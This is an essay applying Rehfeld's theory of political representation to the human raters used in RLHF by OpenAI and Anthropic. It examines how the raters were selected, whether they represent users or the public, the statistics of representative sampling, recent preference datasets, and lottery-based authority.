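Rehfeld gives the example of children who send one sibling to negotiate their allowance with their parents. The negotiation is the function, meaning the job for which someone has to stand in for others. The children are the represented, and the sibling is the representative. The relevant audience is the people who must recognize her for the job to get done. Here that is the parents, because they have the money and she can't negotiate if they refuse to deal with her.

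The parents need a way to tell whether this child speaks for the others. Rehfeld calls the standards an audience uses to decide this its rules of recognition, and they have three parts. The qualified set is everyone who could be chosen, perhaps any child in the family but not the boy next door. The decision rule is the method of choosing, such as a vote or drawing straws. The selection agent is whoever chooses, in this case the children.

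An audience's rules for recognizing a representative needn't be democratic. Suppose the parents announce that they will pick the negotiator themselves, and pick the eldest. If they then treat her as bargaining for all the children, she is the children's representative. Her brothers and sisters may be right that the arrangement is unfair, but she still represents them.

The theory comes to six conditions:

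1. There is a function for which someone has to stand in for a group.
2. The person belongs to the qualified set.
3. The selection agent chooses her.
4. The selection agent follows the decision rule.
5. She accepts the charge, meaning the job of standing in for the group.
6. The relevant audience recognizes her as the group's representative for that function.

The represented don't have to agree to anything. They take part in the choice only if the audience's rules give them a part.

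Rehfeld separates being a representative from being a legitimate or good one. *WPES* (2009), a workshop report on a political theory blog at Washington University in St. Louis, illustrates the distinction with the example of a congressman who rigged his election. He is still his district's representative for the purpose of making national laws, with the federal government as the audience, but his corruption makes him a bad one.

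### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose their raters

For InstructGPT, OpenAI used raters to supply the judgments from which it built a training reward. The raters ranked four to nine answers to a prompt at a time, so a single ranking could yield up to 36 pairwise comparisons.

The qualified set was a pool of candidates from Scale AI and Upwork, whom Ouyang and colleagues assessed in four ways. Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political text, and ranked model answers by quality. The researchers had done both tasks themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also wrote their own answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from one to seven. Finally, they said which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for.

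OpenAI's researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on comparisons, and a score of six out of seven for writing. They made the final choice by judgment because the candidates' assessments of their own abilities couldn't be scored objectively. So the researchers were the selection agent, and their decision rule was to test the candidates and then use their own judgment.

A 75% cutoff is demanding. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so some of them might have missed the cutoff, although the tasks were different. In the allowance example, using such a cutoff would be like the parents choosing the negotiator and preferring a child who already agreed with them about money three times out of four.

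Ouyang and colleagues wanted raters who were "sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups", but could not legally hire people on demographic grounds, so they asked candidates what they knew about cultural groups instead. This was the closest OpenAI came to looking for people who could speak about groups outside the company, though a person can recognize an insult to a group without representing it.

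At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues chose raters differently. They invited Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with the site's "master" qualification. They had also tried workers from other countries and thought their data was considerably worse, based on spot-checks rather than a systematic study. About 20 workers had produced around 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations with the model and kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting discussions would also be better judges of the answers. They later added freelancers from Upwork, with similarly light vetting.

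The team measured only afterward how often these raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers. Agreement averaged about 63%, which the team called poor. Random choices between two answers would match half the time, so a rater who shared the researchers' judgment on 26% of comparisons and tossed a coin for the rest would reach 63% (0.26 + 0.74 / 2). To reach OpenAI's cutoff of 75%, she would have to share their judgment on half of the comparisons (0.5 + 0.5 / 2).

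Both companies set the criteria for raters and chose them. But a person who often disagreed with the researchers had a much better chance of working as a rater for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

### The developer as both selection agent and audience

A rater's choice affects the training reward only if the company building the reward model acts on it, and nobody else has to act. The developer is therefore the relevant audience for this function as well as the selection agent, and it uses its own rules of recognition. If the developer treats its raters as standing for some group, and the raters accept that role, they are the group's representatives for the purpose of setting the reward, even if nobody in the group has heard of them.

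Rehfeld's relevant audience is the people whose recognition the function requires, who may not be the people it affects. The parents are the audience in the allowance example because they set the allowance, even though the children have to live on it. A critic might still argue that the raters' real function is to help decide how a product used by millions of people discusses religion, and that those millions should therefore be the audience. But a developer can change how its model discusses religion without its users recognizing anybody.

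The developer also decides which of the raters' choices count. Anthropic's raters could mark how strongly they preferred an answer. Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

A developer can both pick the representatives and be the audience that has to recognize them, though this may seem odd. Coyne considers a related worry, that raters can't have authority over the developer they answer to, which set up the process. He replies that organizations can create roles with power over themselves and then leave those roles alone, as governments do when they set up independent agencies.

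A developer could keep its distance from its raters, but OpenAI worked closely with InstructGPT's. Its researchers gave the raters feedback and revised their instructions during the project, and they kept the team of raters small partly to make communication easier.

This matters more to Coyne's question than to Rehfeld's. A rater has authority in Coyne's sense only if the developer has reason to follow her choice even when it disagrees with her. A representative in Rehfeld's sense may have no such power. The child who negotiates the allowance can't make her parents pay, but she still represents the other children even if she gets nothing.

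### Whom did the developer recognize them as representing?

A representative always stands for somebody, so to make its raters representatives, a developer has to recognize them as standing for a particular group. It isn't enough to recognize them as competent or to act on what they choose.

In the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's researchers said they did not recognize the model's raters as standing for humanity. They described their aim as showing that a model could be aligned to a "specific human reference group for a specific application". On Rehfeld's theory, the raters therefore did not represent humanity, even for a function in which OpenAI was the only audience whose recognition mattered.

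People's actions, as well as what they write, are evidence of how they treat someone. Parents might treat their daughter as a representative by agreeing with her on a sum that applies to all the children, even if they insist they are only having a chat. Similarly, OpenAI used its raters' choices to train a model for all its customers. But a person can make a decision that affects everyone without representing them, as a caretaker does when setting the thermostat in an office.

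The instructions are better evidence. Ouyang and colleagues' raters had to infer what a prompt's absent writer wanted, and during training they were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. These instructions put the rater in the user's place, so there is a good case that OpenAI recognized its raters as standing in for its users.

The raters arguably also stood in for the researchers, who wrote the instructions and tested candidates for agreement. The two readings are compatible. A junior doctor covering a colleague's shift stands in for the colleague and may also have to speak for an unconscious patient.

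The case that these raters stood for the people a user might harm is much weaker. During training, the order of priorities favored the user, even when the user asked for help with something harmful. OpenAI reversed the order for its final evaluations, telling raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. The same contractors could therefore have stood for somewhat different people at different stages of the project.

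### Did the raters accept the job?

Rehfeld also requires a representative to accept the charge. If the parents decide that their eldest daughter will bargain for all the children, and she refuses, the children have no representative. Salkin (2021) rejects this condition in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* because she thinks an audience can make someone a representative without that person's consent or even knowledge.

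What a rater has accepted depends on what she was told. In an anonymous survey by Ouyang and colleagues, all 19 contractors who replied agreed that the instructions made their task clear, 58% of them strongly, and almost 90% thought they were paid fairly. These replies suggest that the contractors knew their task, but people can know how to rank outputs without knowing what others will say the rankings represent. The survey was also voluntary, and about half the team didn't answer it.

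In its published instructions for final evaluations, OpenAI mentions users, end users and customers. It tells raters not to assume that "the president" means the president of the United States, and to penalize rambling answers. For borderline cases, it suggests that raters imagine being the customer and pick the answer they would rather get from an assistant. It doesn't ask them to speak for their country or for people in general. So the contractors plausibly accepted the job of judging answers on users' behalf, following the researchers' guidance, but it is hard to see how they could have accepted a broader role that they weren't offered.

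| Rehfeld's condition | InstructGPT's raters as representatives of users | The same raters as representatives of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| A function that requires someone to stand in | Judging what an absent user wanted | None that OpenAI gave them |
| Qualified set | Candidates from Upwork and Scale AI | The same candidates |
| Selection agent | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI's researchers |
| Decision rule | Four tests, then the researchers' judgment | The same tests, none of which concerned humanity in general |
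| Acceptance of the charge | Probably, by following the instructions | No sign of it |
| Recognition by the relevant audience | Largely yes, judging by the instructions | No, since the researchers denied it |

Anthropic's raters were in a different position because they brought their own tasks to the model, which made them users as well as judges. They may have been choosing only for themselves. Bai and colleagues told them that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both honest and helpful. But the researchers didn't expect raters to do much fact-checking, and raters often preferred answers with broken web links.

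In the work on harmlessness, a rater who provoked the model and picked the more harmful answer was less like a representative than like a locksmith whom a bank pays to try to break into its safe. It is hard to say which group she would have been agreeing to represent.

Both companies wrote these accounts in 2022 about people they had hired themselves, and raters today may hear something quite different about their work. A rater whose employer doesn't tell her what her choices are for can't have accepted the charge of representing anyone. A developer could easily fix this by adding a paragraph to her contract saying whom it thinks she represents. If she understood it and signed, she would apparently satisfy Rehfeld's condition, even if she needed the money. Saward's stricter conditions concern acceptance by the people represented, not by their representative.

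### When the audience is the public or a regulator

Now suppose the raters' function is instead to assure the public or a regulator that people like them have shaped the model's values. The developer can't do this by recognizing the raters as representatives itself, any more than the children can raise their allowance by recognizing their sister among themselves. The public or the regulator has to recognize the raters, and may use different rules from the developer's.

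A regulator might require that an independent body (the selection agent) choose raters by lottery (the decision rule) from all adult residents of its country (the qualified set). InstructGPT's raters would fail all three requirements. They were freelancers in several countries, chosen by the company that needed the assurance. Among the 19 who answered Ouyang and colleagues' survey, none was 65 or older, and about 90% had a university degree. Of these respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

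Another regulator might care more about competence. Companies choose and pay the accountants who audit them, and regulators accept the results if the accountants have the right qualifications. A regulator that thought about raters this way might approve of OpenAI's tests. But it would probably be recognizing the raters as experts rather than as representatives, just as an auditor doesn't represent the shareholders who read the accounts.

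The regulator and the public are also separate audiences. If a company legally needed a regulator's approval to sell a model, the regulator's recognition would be enough, even if the public had never heard of the raters. But if the company's problem was that people didn't trust the model, the regulator's approval might not help.

Most members of the public probably have no rules of recognition for raters. They know roughly what makes someone a member of parliament, but few have had reason to consider what would entitle someone to judge a chatbot's answers on their behalf. This makes their silence easier to interpret on Rehfeld's theory than on Saward's. An observer applying Saward's test has to ask whether silent people have accepted a claim. On Rehfeld's theory, if the function is to assure people who have never thought about raters, nobody has recognized a representative.

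The 40 raters can therefore represent users for the purpose of setting a reward without representing anyone for the purpose of reassuring the public, because the two functions are different. So a developer can't use its own treatment of the raters as evidence that anyone else should feel represented.

### When the audience is mistaken

Some people might recognize the raters as representatives because they have the facts wrong. Suppose a newspaper reader thinks a random sample of the population can speak for her, and mistakenly believes the company chose its raters that way. She is applying her own rule, but the raters don't satisfy it.

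The congressman's case suggests that a mistake of this kind doesn't prevent representation. The federal government recognized him because it believed he had won an election that he had in fact rigged. According to *WPES*, he remains the representative until something like impeachment or death removes him, even though a strict reading of the requirement that the selection agent follow the decision rule would disqualify him. For Rehfeld, it seems to matter that the audience believes its rules have been followed and acts accordingly.

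If recognition gained by fraud can make someone a representative, recognition gained through a misunderstanding presumably can too. The raters would then represent the public, for the purpose of reassuring readers like this one, as long as those readers kept believing that the raters were a cross-section of it.

There is reason to doubt that the cases are alike. The congressman holds an office that has formal procedures for removal, so his position doesn't depend on what each of his colleagues thinks of him from day to day. A reader's recognition depends only on her belief, and could end as soon as she read that the company had used about 40 contractors it had picked itself.

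The other difference is that the congressman wanted the seat. The raters don't know that some readers consider them a cross-section of the population, so they can't have agreed to represent it. If representatives must accept the role, the raters don't represent the mistaken reader, though she thinks they do. Her belief may still make her more willing to trust the model.

Whether anyone has done wrong depends partly on who caused the mistake. If a developer led readers to believe that its raters were representative, those readers could accuse it of something like the congressman's fraud. They would have a much weaker complaint against InstructGPT's researchers, who wrote that their raters were not representative.

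OpenAI's researchers might have wrongly believed that their contractors judged answers as users would. The contractors would still have stood in for users, though badly, when OpenAI set the reward, because OpenAI treated them as doing so.

### Does the theory make representation too easy?

One objection to this theory is that it lets almost anyone become a representative. A company could recognize its own board as standing for humanity and give it the job of setting the training reward. If the board accepted, it would be humanity's representative under the theory, even if nobody outside the company knew.

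Many theorists would avoid this result by building a moral standard into the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them treat representation as a normative concept, so that explaining what it is partly involves explaining what representatives should do. Rehfeld replies, according to *WPES*, that the standard account confuses these two questions and implies that a person has to represent justly in order to represent at all. The citizens of a dictatorship could then not complain that their delegate to the United Nations represents them unjustly. Rehfeld regards representation as "an instrumental good", something people want for what it gets done, so calling someone a representative does not imply approval.

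The reply works well for the delegate because recognition changes what he can do. His vote counts only if the other delegations recognize him. It is less clear what a developer's recognition of its raters changes. OpenAI could have stopped regarding its raters as standing in for users, kept all their rankings and trained the same model. When a developer replaces raters with an AI model, the training reward still gets set, and nobody would say that users had lost a representative.

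Recognizing raters as representatives should affect what a developer does when it dislikes their choices. If it sees them as standing for users, it has some reason to keep a choice that its own researchers think is wrong, whereas it can freely correct raters it sees as applying its own standard.

By this measure, Anthropic came closer than OpenAI to treating its raters as representing someone else. Its raters disagreed with its researchers on about 37% of comparisons, and it did not remove them for this. But Bai and colleagues relied on the "wisdom of the crowd", which is a reason to trust the data whether or not the raters represent anyone, just as one might trust a crowd's guess at the weight of an ox.

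Rehfeld's later work offers a partial way around the dispute over the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 2009 article splits the old question of whether lawmakers should follow their voters' wishes or their own judgment into three questions: whose good a lawmaker aims at, whose judgment she relies on, and how responsive she is to sanctions.

When producing training data, InstructGPT's raters aimed mainly at the good of the user. They relied partly on their own judgment and partly on the researchers'. Only OpenAI and the companies through which it hired them could sanction them, so they were in the position of a lawmaker who serves one group but answers to another. A user who disliked a rater's choice had no way to identify or dismiss her.

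In *The Concepts of Representation*, Rehfeld (2011) replied to the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, who disagreed with him about how to define the term. Pitkin had called representation a "single highly complex concept", but Rehfeld argued that developing several separate concepts would be more useful. He also suggested that failing to find real instances of a case he had described was not in itself a reason to give up the concept.

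A developer can make its raters representatives in a thin sense by recognizing them as such, and InstructGPT's raters probably represented OpenAI's users in that sense. But a developer needs more than its own recognition when it defends a model's values to critics. It is asking them to accept the model because of who judged its answers, so they are the relevant audience, and they are free to use stricter rules than the developer did for deciding who counts as a representative.

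## Would a representative sample of raters make the claim good?

A developer criticized for relying on 40 contractors it chose itself could instead match its raters to a country's population by age, sex, education and politics. It could then say with more confidence that they represent the public. This would answer critics who doubt that the raters resemble the public, but not obviously those who ask what entitles the raters to speak for the public.

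### Resemblance and permission

The word "representative" makes these two complaints easy to confuse. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the word's separate histories in statistics and politics. In statistics, the question is whether people can draw conclusions about the whole from a part. The statistician Anders Kiaer, who in 1895 proposed surveying samples instead of entire populations, argued that a sample could be an "approximate miniature" of a country. In politics, likeness is only one reason to let some people represent others, and it competes with expertise, authorization and accountability.

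The history of American crop statistics shows that people can be a representative sample of a group without speaking for it. In 1862 a farming magazine asked its readers in every town to select a man of good judgment to estimate the local harvest, and the Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These volunteers were useful because they knew more than other farmers about their neighbors' fields. When their estimates proved unreliable in the 1920s, the department began asking farmers only about their own farms, so it now mattered whether those farmers were typical. It eventually turned to random sampling. The farmers had become examples rather than spokesmen, and Chasalow and Levy quote the verdict that "representativity had replaced participation". The department used the figures more for its own planning than for the farmers' benefit.

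George Gallup combined the two meanings when he promoted his opinion polls in the 1930s and 1940s. He called them sampling referendums that would restore the "voice of the common man". But the polls were closely linked to market research, and the people who answered had no control over what anyone did with the results. A developer that advertises a representative pool of raters could create the same impression that the public has spoken, even if its statistics are sound.

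### Forty raters and fifteen hundred

Suppose a developer draws n people at random from a population and asks them a yes-or-no question, such as whether they prefer answer A to answer B. The usual margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who say yes. The multiplier 1.96 makes the margin wide enough to include the population's true share in about 95 samples out of 100. The margin is largest when opinion is evenly divided. It is then about 15 percentage points for 40 people and about 2.5 for 1,500.

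If 40 randomly drawn people split evenly between A and B, the population could still favor either answer by almost two to one. The size of the population, whether Iceland's or India's, makes hardly any difference. Small groups are an even bigger problem. A random draw of 40 people will miss a group that makes up 2% of the population about 45% of the time (0.98^40). A draw of 1,500 will include about 30 of its members, but the margin of error for those 30 is still 18 points.

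Asking the same people more questions doesn't make a sample more representative. Anthropic's published preference data contain 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters, and most came from 28 of them. A developer would learn a good deal about one rater's taste from a thousand more of her choices, but nothing about the taste of people who weren't asked.

These margins don't apply to hired raters, because the formula measures only the error that comes from random sampling. In a random sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, but people who have never signed up with a labeling company have no chance of being hired through one. Those who do sign up tend to have a computer and spare time and to want the money, and many projects also require English. The developer may then screen the applicants.

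A larger pool of the same kind of people doesn't correct the skew. For *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026) collected 44,226 choices from 8,167 players of interactive story games. A random sample of that many people would have a margin of error of about one percentage point, but this sample included only people who had chosen to play. George Gallup blamed the *Literary Digest* poll's wrong prediction of the 1936 presidential election on the magazine's concern with the size of its sample instead of its makeup.

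A developer can instead set quotas so that its raters match the population in age or ethnicity. This works to the extent that those traits predict people's preferences. Chasalow and Levy mention a textbook example in which a researcher who knows everyone's left arm length estimates the average right arm length by measuring people with average left arms. Age and sex are probably much weaker predictors of how someone wants a model to discuss abortion than left arm length is of right arm length.

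### Datasets with wider pools

Several teams have tried to recruit more varied raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants online. The participants included a British and an American sample of 300 people each, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the data. Participants talked to 21 models about subjects they chose and rated the answers from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines about what made an answer good.

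The models' rankings depended on who was asked. One version of Llama fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven among those in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since rankings based on random groups of 100 participants also varied a lot.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everyone. All-male groups tended to choose models that other people liked less. In the American data, groups of 100 white participants seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100 did, but worse for people who weren't white. A developer that looked only at average satisfaction would have missed the second effect. Even the most popular model was American participants' first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three randomly picked models.

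Researchers at Meta later surveyed the public before building a larger dataset, Community Alignment. For the survey, reported in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to everyday requests, and some of the answers leaned toward traditional or secular values. People disagreed substantially within each country on these questions, but the countries differed little from one another. A developer that hired raters from many countries but only one social class in each could therefore miss most of the disagreement.

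For the dataset, Meta hired 3,603 raters in the same five countries through a labeling company. Meta told them to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. OpenAI had asked nearly the opposite of the raters who judged its summaries. The researchers aimed to match each country's users of generative AI rather than its whole population, so even a perfect match would have left out people who are affected by the models but don't use them.

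They had trouble reaching that target. Raters over 55 often needed help by video call, 69% of the Indian raters were men, and all raters had to know some English. The team then selected subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but this did little to balance education levels. About 77% of the American raters had at least finished a degree, both in the full sample and in the balanced subset. In the abstract, the team calls Community Alignment the "most representative" dataset of its kind, but it avoids that word for the balanced subsets in a footnote and warns readers in an appendix not to treat them as fully representative.

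*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports a comparison of 28 models by 23,404 people in Britain and the United States. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons aged 55 or over. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and sells this kind of recruitment, though that alone is no reason to doubt the figures.

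In the newest of these datasets, none of the people said to be represented judged an answer. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) started from the replies of 2,000 people to a long-running survey of values, 100 from each of 20 countries. AI models read each person's replies and invented requests, along with an answer the person would supposedly prefer and one they would reject, producing about 500,000 comparisons. In blind tests, evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged that models trained on such data gave answers more typical of their country's values.

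That is good evidence that the data carry information about national values. But Zhang and colleagues point out that it is unclear how general attitudes in such surveys translate into preferences about a model's answers. PLURAL also follows the same pattern as the history of the crop reporters. It has population-matched samples for 20 countries, compared with PRISM's two, but the people it describes have less to do.

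| Data | People | Researchers' wording | How they matched people to a population |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, British and American samples | 300 in each country | "census-representative" | Age, gender and ethnicity |
| Meta's survey | 15,000 in five countries | "nationally representative" | Age, gender, education and region, plus race in the United States |
| Community Alignment, balanced subsets | 2,215 in five countries | "balanced" | Age, gender and ethnicity |
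| Prolific's comparison of models | 23,404 in two countries | "demographically stratified" | Recruitment by age, ethnicity and politics, then weighting to the census |
| PLURAL | 2,000 in 20 countries, who compared no answers | "representing people" | Sex, age and education |

All of these phrases are about resemblance. None of the teams says that its participants authorized anyone to act for a country. Kirk and colleagues come closest to a political claim, since they present participation as a matter of justice. But they also call the participation in PRISM "thin" because the people who give feedback rarely share in the profits.

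### What a better sample can't express

Even a perfectly representative sample of raters can choose only among the answers a developer shows them. Zhang and colleagues compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. When they had 21 models each write four answers to everyday requests, 60–80% of the sets of four contained no answer that leaned toward traditional values or toward economic and physical security. A devout rater who sees four secular answers will pick one of them, and the developer will record it as her preference. The team got more varied choices by asking one model for four answers that reflected diverse values.

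Even with a better sample, a developer would also have to decide what to do when people disagree. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read what PRISM's 1,500 participants had written about how a model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. These percentages are approximate because the two coders agreed only moderately on how to classify the replies. Some people who wanted truthfulness meant that a model should cite sources, others that it should follow experts, and a few that it should offer unpopular views. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale consider unrepresentative samples a more straightforward problem than deciding what a model should be aligned to.

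### Could a lottery give raters authority?

A defender of random sampling can reply that a lottery does more than select raters who resemble the population. If everyone has the same chance of selection, those left out can't complain that someone favored the people chosen. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero goes further in *Against Elections* (2014). He thinks choosing political officials by lottery would be legitimate, and better than electing them (see the article's opening, reproduced in the blog post *Alex Guerrero*, 2014). He argues that elections make officials accountable only if voters can judge what officials do, and that on most issues voters know too little.

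Coyne uses this argument to support his idea of raters as a "mini-legislature". He argues that this group could have authority if its members were a random or representative selection of the population and the developer had consented to follow its decisions. He accepts that it would have no other claim to authority, since nobody elected it. He adds that developers seldom consent explicitly, but that the way they design the raters' job can show their consent.

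A company could give its consent by promising in advance to train its model on whatever the group decided. If it then removed members who disagreed with its researchers, it would break that promise. Nobody made such a promise to PRISM's participants. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of their work depends on developers and regulators, because participation requires "being asked and being heard".

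But the developer's consent binds only the developer. Like any promise, it gives the raters a claim against the company. It doesn't give a user who dislikes the result a reason to accept it, so any authority the result has over her must come from the lottery alone.

There is good reason to doubt that a representative sample of raters can make the claim good. Twelve randomly selected people can convict a defendant in court because people already accept the court. If a newspaper selected 12 people just as carefully and showed them the same evidence, it could only publish their verdict. On this view, a lottery is a fair way to fill a position, but an accepted institution has to create the position first.

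Real bodies chosen by lot fit this view. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024) recounts how the Irish citizens' assembly on abortion led to a referendum, so voters had a say before abortion was legalized. According to *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020), the first permanent chamber chosen by lot was founded in 2019 within a regional parliament in Belgium. Meta's researchers picked their balanced subsets with an algorithm that Bailey Flanigan and colleagues had designed for selecting citizens' assemblies, but the 350 Americans in one subset gained no authority over anybody.

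Organizers of such assemblies usually invite people at random, but some groups are much more likely to accept, so the organizers use quotas to choose among the volunteers. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) explains that correcting this skew makes it impossible to give every volunteer exactly the same chance. So if people accept the assembly's role, it can't be because the lottery was perfectly equal.

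The objection shouldn't be taken to make the lottery irrelevant. A court that people accept would soon lose their trust if it let the prosecutor pick the jury. And every accepted institution was once new, so a company could in principle found one that people came to respect. But even some supporters of choosing representatives by lot want more than a random draw. The blog post *Landemore* (2021) complains that the political theorist Hélène Landemore makes the legitimacy of such bodies depend on "authorization". The post favors judging them by their effects. By that standard, a developer would have to show that its raters produced a good model, and random selection would be only a means to that.

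The objection seems right about raters as companies now use them. A legislature could change this by creating a panel chosen by lot and requiring developers to follow its decisions on, say, how models discuss elections. The panel's work would probably be very different from rating. A rater usually compares a few answers alone, while members of Guerrero's proposed legislatures, as Boston Review's *Lottocracy* describes them, would hear from experts, advocates and people affected, and deliberate together before voting.

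### What better sampling repairs

Better sampling makes a developer's statements about people more accurate, provided the developer specifies which people they describe. Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word "representative" can "rarely stand alone", because readers need to know which population a sample represents and in what respects. A statement such as "Humans prefer our model's answers" omits both details.

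Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose a developer drew 1,500 Brazilian adults at random, all of them replied, and 60% preferred the religious answer. The developer could then report that about 60% of Brazilian adults prefer that answer to the secular one, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. The claim would clearly be about Brazilian adults and not humanity, and another team could check it by drawing a new sample. But a Brazilian among the other 40% could accept the figure and still ask why the majority's preference should decide how the model talks to her about a death in her family.

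## What follows if nobody outside the company accepted the claim?

A developer could tell the Brazilian user that it doesn't owe her an explanation, because it made the product, she is free not to use it, and nobody promised her a say in how it talks about death. If that is a good answer, it hardly matters whether anyone outside the company accepted that the raters represent people in general. Critics think it does matter, but they disagree about whether the developer has only lost a justification for its choices or has done something wrong.

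### The tasting panel

A developer can say that it uses raters the way a biscuit company uses tasters. Suppose the company pays 40 people to compare two recipes and sells the one that most of them choose. The tasters don't represent anyone, and the company needs nobody's permission to follow or ignore their advice. If the biscuits are too sweet, people will buy another brand.

Coyne gives this defense a stronger basis than the customer's freedom to shop elsewhere. He says developers have a stake in what their models write because they own the models, have reputations to protect and perhaps have an interest in free speech. He thinks these rights matter most for style and helpfulness, but also matter somewhat for other things.

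Having many users doesn't by itself refute the defense. A soft drink company with a billion customers can still change its recipe without a public vote. Wide use matters more when people can't easily avoid a product, or when it influences something they would otherwise decide together. If most students in a country ask the same assistant about an election, one company's idea of balance will affect the result for people who have never used it. Coyne wants democratic input on this kind of question.

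Public approval can't settle every important question, however. A wrong dose of medicine is unsafe even if people vote for it. This defense applies to much of raters' work, since they often judge accuracy, clarity or tone.

The developer's ownership of the model is a weaker defence when a government uses the model. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to sort applications, and the model learned from raters what a believable account of hardship sounds like. An applicant can't take her case to a rival office. Coyne holds that decisions made with language models are more legitimate when they rely on the judgments of a broader and more representative body. But the office seems mainly responsible for providing that legitimacy. A carmaker needs no public mandate to build the cars that the police drive, but the police have to answer for how they drive them. Here, the office chose to let the raters'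 judgments count against a citizen, and the developer's ownership of the model doesn't justify that choice.

A company that uses the tasting-panel defense also has to present its decisions as its own. It can't tell critics that its assistant's politics are the company's business and also claim that they are what humans prefer. The biscuit company never asks anyone to accept a recipe on the grounds that humanity chose it. A developer that doesn't claim its raters speak for humanity can use the defense for most of what its model does.

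### A claim that nobody has redeemed

On this view, a developer gains no legitimacy for its decisions by offering "human preferences" as a reason to accept its model's values. The phrase may accurately describe what the raters chose, and in Fossen's terms it may even be a fair portrayal of what other people would choose. But the developer is in much the same position as a restaurant with a sign that reads "Voted best in town" when only its waiters voted. The waiters may have counted the votes honestly, and the food may be excellent, but a visitor who learns who voted has one less reason to go in.

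For both Saward and Rehfeld, the developer's acceptance alone would not make the raters legitimate representatives. Saward holds that a claim gains democratic legitimacy when the people it concerns accept it, so a claim they never had a chance to consider hasn't gained any. Rehfeld would allow that the developer's recognition can make raters representatives for the purpose of setting the training reward. But he treats legitimacy as a separate question, so the developer would still have to show that the arrangement was just.

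The theories also differ on what would happen if people changed their minds. Suppose a newspaper published a full account of a company's raters, and after a long public argument most people were content with them. In Saward's theory, the claim would start to gain democratic legitimacy, though it could lose it again if people later turned against it. In Rehfeld's theory, the raters might become the public's representatives for the purpose of reassuring it, if they agreed to the role, but this wouldn't settle whether they had any right to it.

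Saward distinguishes democratic legitimacy from moral and political legitimacy, and doesn't assume that what people choose is right by some independent standard of justice. On his account, a lack of acceptance wouldn't show that the model is bad. The model could still treat its users fairly, just as a model approved by a majority could treat the minority badly. The developer would lose one argument for its model but may have better ones, for example that the model rarely gets facts wrong.

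The lack of outside acceptance may matter almost not at all to a developer whose model summarizes emails. It matters more on questions where reasonable people persistently disagree and no fact or shared standard settles the answer. Coyne thinks that on such questions the developer must either act on its own preferences or give the decision to people with the authority to make it. If nobody has accepted the raters as having that authority, the developer is acting on its own preferences, even if it calls the data "human feedback".

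### Who elected the developer?

*Who Elected Oxfam? A Democratic Defense of Self-Appointed Representatives* (2018), by Laura Montanaro, takes its title from the common complaint that nobody elected the charity. Montanaro discusses Oxfam as an organization that appointed itself to represent the poor. If a charity can do this legitimately, perhaps an AI developer, also unelected, can appoint itself to say what people want from AI.

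Saward sees advantages in unelected representatives. They can take up a neglected grievance, respond quickly to events and speak for people in several countries at once. A developer with raters on three continents might similarly notice wishes that a national legislature would never discuss. But Saward also points out that because nobody elected these representatives, their success may depend on appealing openly to the people they want to represent. Developers have seldom done this, and have used their broadest wording mostly in papers for other researchers.

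Montanaro would still require that the people affected by a decision have a presence in it and be able to authorize their representative and hold her to account. Raters who happen to want the same things as affected people may give them some presence, but only a little when a rater can only pick one of two answers. Authorization is harder to find. Investors and customers can give a developer money or withhold it, but the job applicant whose letter a model summarized did nothing that could count as authorizing anyone.

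Accountability has two meanings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the political theorist Jane Mansbridge. It can mean that representatives explain what they did and why, or that they are exposed to sanctions. A developer could easily explain how it chose and instructed its raters, and affected people could then question it. It is less clear whether they could also impose sanctions. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane described seven ways to constrain international organizations that no electorate can dismiss, and most of these constraints have some counterpart for a developer.

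| Type of accountability | Who could use it against a developer | What the job applicant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Executives, who can dismiss staff or change their tasks | Nothing |
| Supervisory | A body with power over the company, such as a regulator | Complain to it |
| Fiscal | Funders, who can withhold money | Nothing |
| Legal | Courts | Sue, if the developer broke a law that protects her |
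| Market | Customers and investors | Very little, since she buys nothing from the developer |
| Peer | Other developers that evaluate its work | Nothing |
| Public reputational | Anyone who can damage its name | Publicize her case, if she finds out about the model |

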